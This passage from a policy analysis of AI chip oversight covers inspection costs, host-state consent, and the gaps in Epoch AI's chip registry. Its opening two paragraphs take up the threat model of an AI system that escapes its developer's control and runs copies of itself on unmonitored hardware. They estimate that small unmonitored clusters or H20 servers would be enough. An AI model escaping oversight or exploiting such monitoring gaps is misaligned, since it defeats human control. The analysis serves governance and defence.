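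Oversight would have to meet a different test if the concern is an AI system that acquires computing power for itself. Such a system might only need to run copies of an existing model, which takes much less computing power than training a new one. Neither scheme deals with this case in detail. Shavit's scheme does not cover the spread of trained models, and Shavit notes that people can run a copied model on consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues say that governments would need more invasive controls than those in their draft if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running.

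Memory matters more than H100e for running an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. One eight-chip H20 server can hold a model the size of DeepSeek's R1. If 1 percent of China's H20s went unmonitored, they could run about 1,870 copies, although they equal only 2,200 H100e. Even an unmonitored cluster within the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100e could hold a copy. Shavit's argument about the shrinking share of old chips is therefore reasonable for frontier training but gives little reassurance about an escaped system.

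### Cost, consent and incomplete records

On-site inspections are the most reliable check but also among the most expensive. The Bureau of Industry and Security struggles to enforce its existing rules, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that private auditors do much of the inspecting and visit only high-risk sites. Scher and colleagues argue that the rule would burden very few individuals, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would still affect many universities and small companies.

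The host state's consent is harder to buy. Shavit says the scheme works only with the continuous consent of the country or company under inspection, and compares it to nuclear arms control. Countries might accept inspections in return for assurance that their rivals are following the same rules, or for access to chips they can't otherwise buy. The draft agreement would let members sell new AI chips only to other members. This would be a strong incentive for Malaysia to join, but a weaker one for China as Huawei increases production. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was willing to accept such an agreement in 2025.

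Even with consent, the records would have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company. These figures appear to be in H100e, since they match Epoch AI's world total. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of the rest, but about a million could remain unaccounted for.

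The usual reply is that a registry doesn't need to be complete to be useful, because investigators can compare it with electricity records, interviews and reports from whistleblowers. Nuclear inspections offer some support for this. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the sites that Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons program. The agency later began using a much wider range of information about each country. For old chips, a similar approach would work best on clusters of thousands, which employ many people and use a lot of power. A few servers in an office building leave much less evidence.
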